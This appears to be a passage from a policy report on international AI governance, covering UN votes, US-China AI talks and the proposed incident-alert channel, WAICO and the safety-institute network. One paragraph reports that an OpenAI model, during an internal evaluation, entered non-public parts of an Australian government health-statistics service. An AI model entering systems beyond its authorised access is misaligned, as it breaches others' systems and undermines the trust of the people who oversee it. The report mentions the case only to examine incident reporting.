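The countries that voted against the draft gave different reasons. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies and approaches. RAPSI reports that some states had complained during the negotiations about the draft's emphasis on open-source technology, and that Russia removed the most contentious passages. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain cited the lack of consensus.

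Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said instead that some states did not want a text that put help for developing countries first or expressed concern about a few companies and countries controlling the technology. This may be partly true, but it cannot explain why Zambia abstained. Zambia and China jointly lead a UN group on AI capacity-building, and Zambia complained that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

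The EU welcomed the Panel in February but voted in November against a resolution supporting it. Counting the 57 votes as opposition to the Panel itself would misrepresent the EU's position.

### The reasons each government gives

The United States objects to global AI rules partly on economic grounds. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that international bodies tend to promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and accused the Chinese Communist Party of gaining influence in them. The administration would rather spread its standards by exporting American chips, models and software. According to CSIS, it also doubts the large-scale dangers that might justify global rules, since Kratsios has dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation".

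Another argument, about sovereignty, is that most UN members have no frontier AI company and so could vote for rules whose costs would fall largely on American firms. This is a reasonable worry about a body with power to regulate, but a weaker objection to the Panel, which summarises research, or to the Dialogue, which cannot compel anyone to act. The United States seems to fear what such bodies could lead to. When it opposed a resolution on military AI in 2025, it warned of a "path of creating a global governance regime", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports.

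On 19 November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His administration had agreed in September to hold talks with Beijing on AI risks, so it does not object to all discussion of them.

China argues that every country should have a say in the rules for a technology that will affect it, and that only the UN gives every country one. Its representatives warn that AI governance could otherwise become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". At the Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", an evident reference to the American chip controls. Many developing countries also want a voice and practical help, and would have reason to even without China's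 urging.

China also has an interest in working through the UN. CSIS thinks the Chinese leadership sees it as a place to weaken American leadership and win friends, especially while Washington is withdrawing. A norm against technological barriers would also apply to export controls. China has pursued the same aims outside the UN by founding WAICO.

So far, China has mostly asked for access, representation and capacity-building. These requests would suit a Frontier AI Collaborative or a Commission with broad membership, but they are little evidence of whether China would let an Advanced AI Governance Organization monitor Chinese developers. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw evidence of human-level AI, while others thought recent American models had already begun to change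 their minds.

### What is planned for 2027

The Global Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, alongside a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. It currently has no mandate to meet after that, although the Panel's members serve until February 2029. Governments will therefore have to decide whether to renew the Dialogue, and the United States could oppose it again. Switzerland has offered to host the next AI summit in Geneva, also in 2027.

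On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a more demanding agreement, the "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

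Independent checks, the third of these, would be the hardest. A sentence in favour of human oversight would commit neither government to much. Independent checks could require American companies to accept outside scrutiny that their government might call robust regulation, and would require China to open its developers to a kind of inspection that was not in any of the texts it has endorsed. The drafters could keep both countries in the Compact by letting each choose its own checkers, but the Compact would then do little to reassure either country about the other.

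### How far past positions are a guide

American policy has changed a great deal, and not only when a new party took power. In 2019, during Trump's first term, the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles and welcomed the G20's similar ones. In 2020 it helped found the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. The Biden administration supported the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. A forecast based on this record in 2020 or 2024 would have been badly wrong by September 2025.

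The United States also reversed its vote on military AI. In 2024 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a draft resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with only North Korea and Russia opposed, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted yes, but in 2025 it voted no on a similar resolution, alongside North Korea, Russia, Israel and Burundi.

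In 2025 the Assembly also called for humans to keep control over nuclear command systems that use AI, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted no. China was the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that did not vote against it. The Trump administration's dislike of global governance does not fully explain the American vote, since Britain and France, allies that support AI cooperation elsewhere, also voted no.

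China's record is steadier. It has had the same leadership throughout, and most of the texts have called for things it already wanted. China would therefore be fairly predictable in endorsing another UN declaration on development, but its record is much weaker evidence of whether it would accept an agreement that restrained its companies.

When a text is easy to endorse, a refusal reveals more about a government than a signature does, because the government has given up a gesture of goodwill to make a point. But the United States refused to sign in Paris and then endorsed a text in New Delhi only a year later, under the same president.

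## What the two governments have set up, together and apart

At a summit in California in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and Xu and Yang (2024) reported in China Daily that both sides called the meeting "constructive". Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* noted that China's account of a high-level meeting that August indicated that a second round would follow, but it never took place.

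The two sides wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated them largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, as it had earlier treated climate talks. The National Security Council and the State Department led for Washington, which was more interested in managing particular risks.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not settle how much AI may do before a human decides, for instance in sorting warnings of an attack. An article from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends that the two countries identify red lines both can accept.

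The talks resumed only under Donald Trump, who agreed with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

### The September agreement

On 20 September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York during their eighth round of trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

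Placing AI in the trade talks puts it before senior officials who already meet regularly. It also means that a dispute over tariffs could interrupt discussions of AI safety, and that officials who work mainly on trade are running those discussions.

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, and the two governments published their accounts of the outcome on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passage on AI from each, and the two passages are nearly identical.

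| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Name for the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of an agreed term |

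Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, but Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same systems. But the White House announced an agreement on terminology that does not appear in the Chinese text. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of eight items, after cooperation against drugs and before the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

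Neither government said which incidents it would have to report. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) also found it unclear what kind of notification each side would give. By mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

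In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese government system instead, Washington would first have had to hear about it from OpenAI, then decide whether an intrusion with no known harm was serious enough to report to Beijing. American officials would have had good reason to report it quickly, because Chinese security staff might find the traces and take them for American hacking. But a report would also have told Beijing something about what the model could do, which would have given them some reason to wait.

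In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, either side could misread a technical event as an attack. Shared criteria would not be enough if one side did not answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The September outcomes included a promise that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but the governments have not explained how the AI channel would relate to it.

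The channel also cannot replace verification, because it relies on each government to report its own incidents. A government secretly breaking an agreement would be very unlikely to report the violation.

### What happened in November

Bessent set out Washington's aims for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

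The exchange on testing could matter most for future institutions. If American and Chinese experts used similar tests, each side could understand the other's results, which any common safety standard would require. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. But China's public summary of the September deal did not list testing, so this was an American agenda that Beijing had not publicly accepted.

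On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later. The dialogue can evidently continue despite new export controls, perhaps because the two sides have kept that subject out of their talks.

After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) contain two versions of this rule. One is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other is that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". If a ship's AI defences fired at an incoming missile without a sailor's involvement, they would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

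Neither version appears in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account records Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" but includes no specific safety mechanism.

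American officials have described more agreement on terminology, testing plans and the military rule than the Chinese accounts confirm. Beijing may just prefer shorter summaries. But an institution would need a single text that both governments accepted, and they have not yet published one even for the dialogue.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. The governments had announced no separate date for it by 17 November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a session between officials or any progress on the incident channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

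### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has meanwhile founded an international organisation without the United States. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Its founding agreement had 29 signatories on 16 July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres was present.

Chinese officials said WAICO should encourage joint innovation, narrow the gap in AI access between richer and poorer countries, and coordinate AI governance. The first two aims make it most similar to the Frontier AI Collaborative. China can already share its open-weight models without American help, but sparing computing power would be harder.

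WAICO's third aim could lead it towards the work of a Commission or a Governance Organization. At a conference in Shanghai the day after the signing, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, EconoTimes reported. WAICO could publish such standards, and members that buy Chinese AI might adopt them. But none of WAICO's stated aims requires the power to inspect a data centre or to stop a company from releasing a model.

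The number of signatories is small compared with the 80 or so countries in China's UN group on AI capacity-building. Some governments may still be deciding, while others may want Chinese help without joining a Chinese-led organisation. Signatories are also not necessarily members yet, because a state normally has to ratify such an agreement before it is bound by it.

The nearest US equivalent to WAICO is Pax Silica, a coalition of friendly countries that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. It covers minerals, chips and investment, so it does not provide the missing safety rules either.

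### The safety report and the network of institutes

Apart from the UN Panel, the nearest thing to a Commission on Frontier AI is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, the UN Panel's co-chair, also chairs the report. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. The experts summarise research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI but do not recommend policies.

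Bengio confirmed that the United States declined to back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. China and Britain continued to support it. The report is not a UN project, so Washington's complaint about the UN Panel, that the UN had exceeded its mandate, cannot explain this refusal.

The withdrawal hurt the report less than it might have, because many of its contributors work at American universities and take part as individuals. But it also lets American officials ignore the findings more easily. Chinese scientists take part too. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, was a senior adviser to the first edition.

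The international network of government AI safety institutes is the closest existing body to an AI Safety Project, though it has no common laboratory or large shared budget. It held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Their experts have run joint tests of AI models, partly to find out why different teams get different results from the same system.

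The Trump administration stayed in the network, but in 2025 it dropped "safety" from the American institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At the end of that year the network also replaced "safety" in its own name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The administration seems more willing to cooperate on technical methods than to endorse international conclusions about risk.

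China was not among the network's founding members. In February 2025 several Chinese research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association is a coalition of existing organisations, so the network would have to settle who could make commitments on China's behalf before admitting it.

Even without Chinese members, the network's institutes can study Chinese open-weight models, as the American institute did in 2025 with DeepSeek's models. But they cannot learn from outside how Chinese developers test their unreleased models, or persuade those developers to adopt the network's methods. The exchange on testing that Bessent described might allow both, which would make it more valuable than another declaration of principles.

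### Whether the talks lead to shared institutions

Several analysts hope that direct talks will lead to broader cooperation. Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for practical cooperation alongside competition. The article, from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, suggests that the two countries could also advance global AI governance together, and that meetings of scholars and retired officers can build a consensus that officials can use later. In the United States, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before a crisis comes.

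The Chinese government also links the talks to wider AI governance. After the May summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leading AI powers needed to work together to improve AI governance for the common welfare of the international community. In September, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

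Washington has rejected this link. After the September deal, Kratsios wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global regulation on the same day he discussed AI with Xi.

The military rule supports the same conclusion. If Bessent's account is right, the Trump administration accepted, in talks with China alone, a principle much like the one on nuclear command that it had voted against at the UN a year earlier. Bilateral talks let Washington deal with the government whose AI worries it most without giving other countries a say. For the United States, they look more like a replacement for international institutions than a step towards them.

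China's intentions are harder to determine, because it is pursuing both bilateral talks and multilateral institutions. It could use the talks to prepare for shared institutions, or to manage relations with Washington while it builds up WAICO and supports the UN bodies. Its conduct in 2024 fits the second possibility at least as well, since it valued the Geneva talks largely for the sake of the relationship. Those talks, which a China Daily headline at the time called a platform for contributing to global AI regulation, consisted of only one meeting.

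Cold War history is somewhat encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments into wanting these agreements, so the hotline probably did not cause the treaty.

The rules for reporting nuclear accidents are a closer model for the incident channel. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months later the United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed a convention, negotiated through the IAEA, that obliges states to report nuclear accidents. The duty to report depends mainly on whether radiation could cross a border and affect safety in another state. American and Chinese officials could likewise define a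 reportable AI incident by its possible effects abroad, and then open the arrangement to countries such as Australia, which the present channel leaves out. The Trump administration might accept such a duty more easily than global regulation, because it would not limit what American companies may build.
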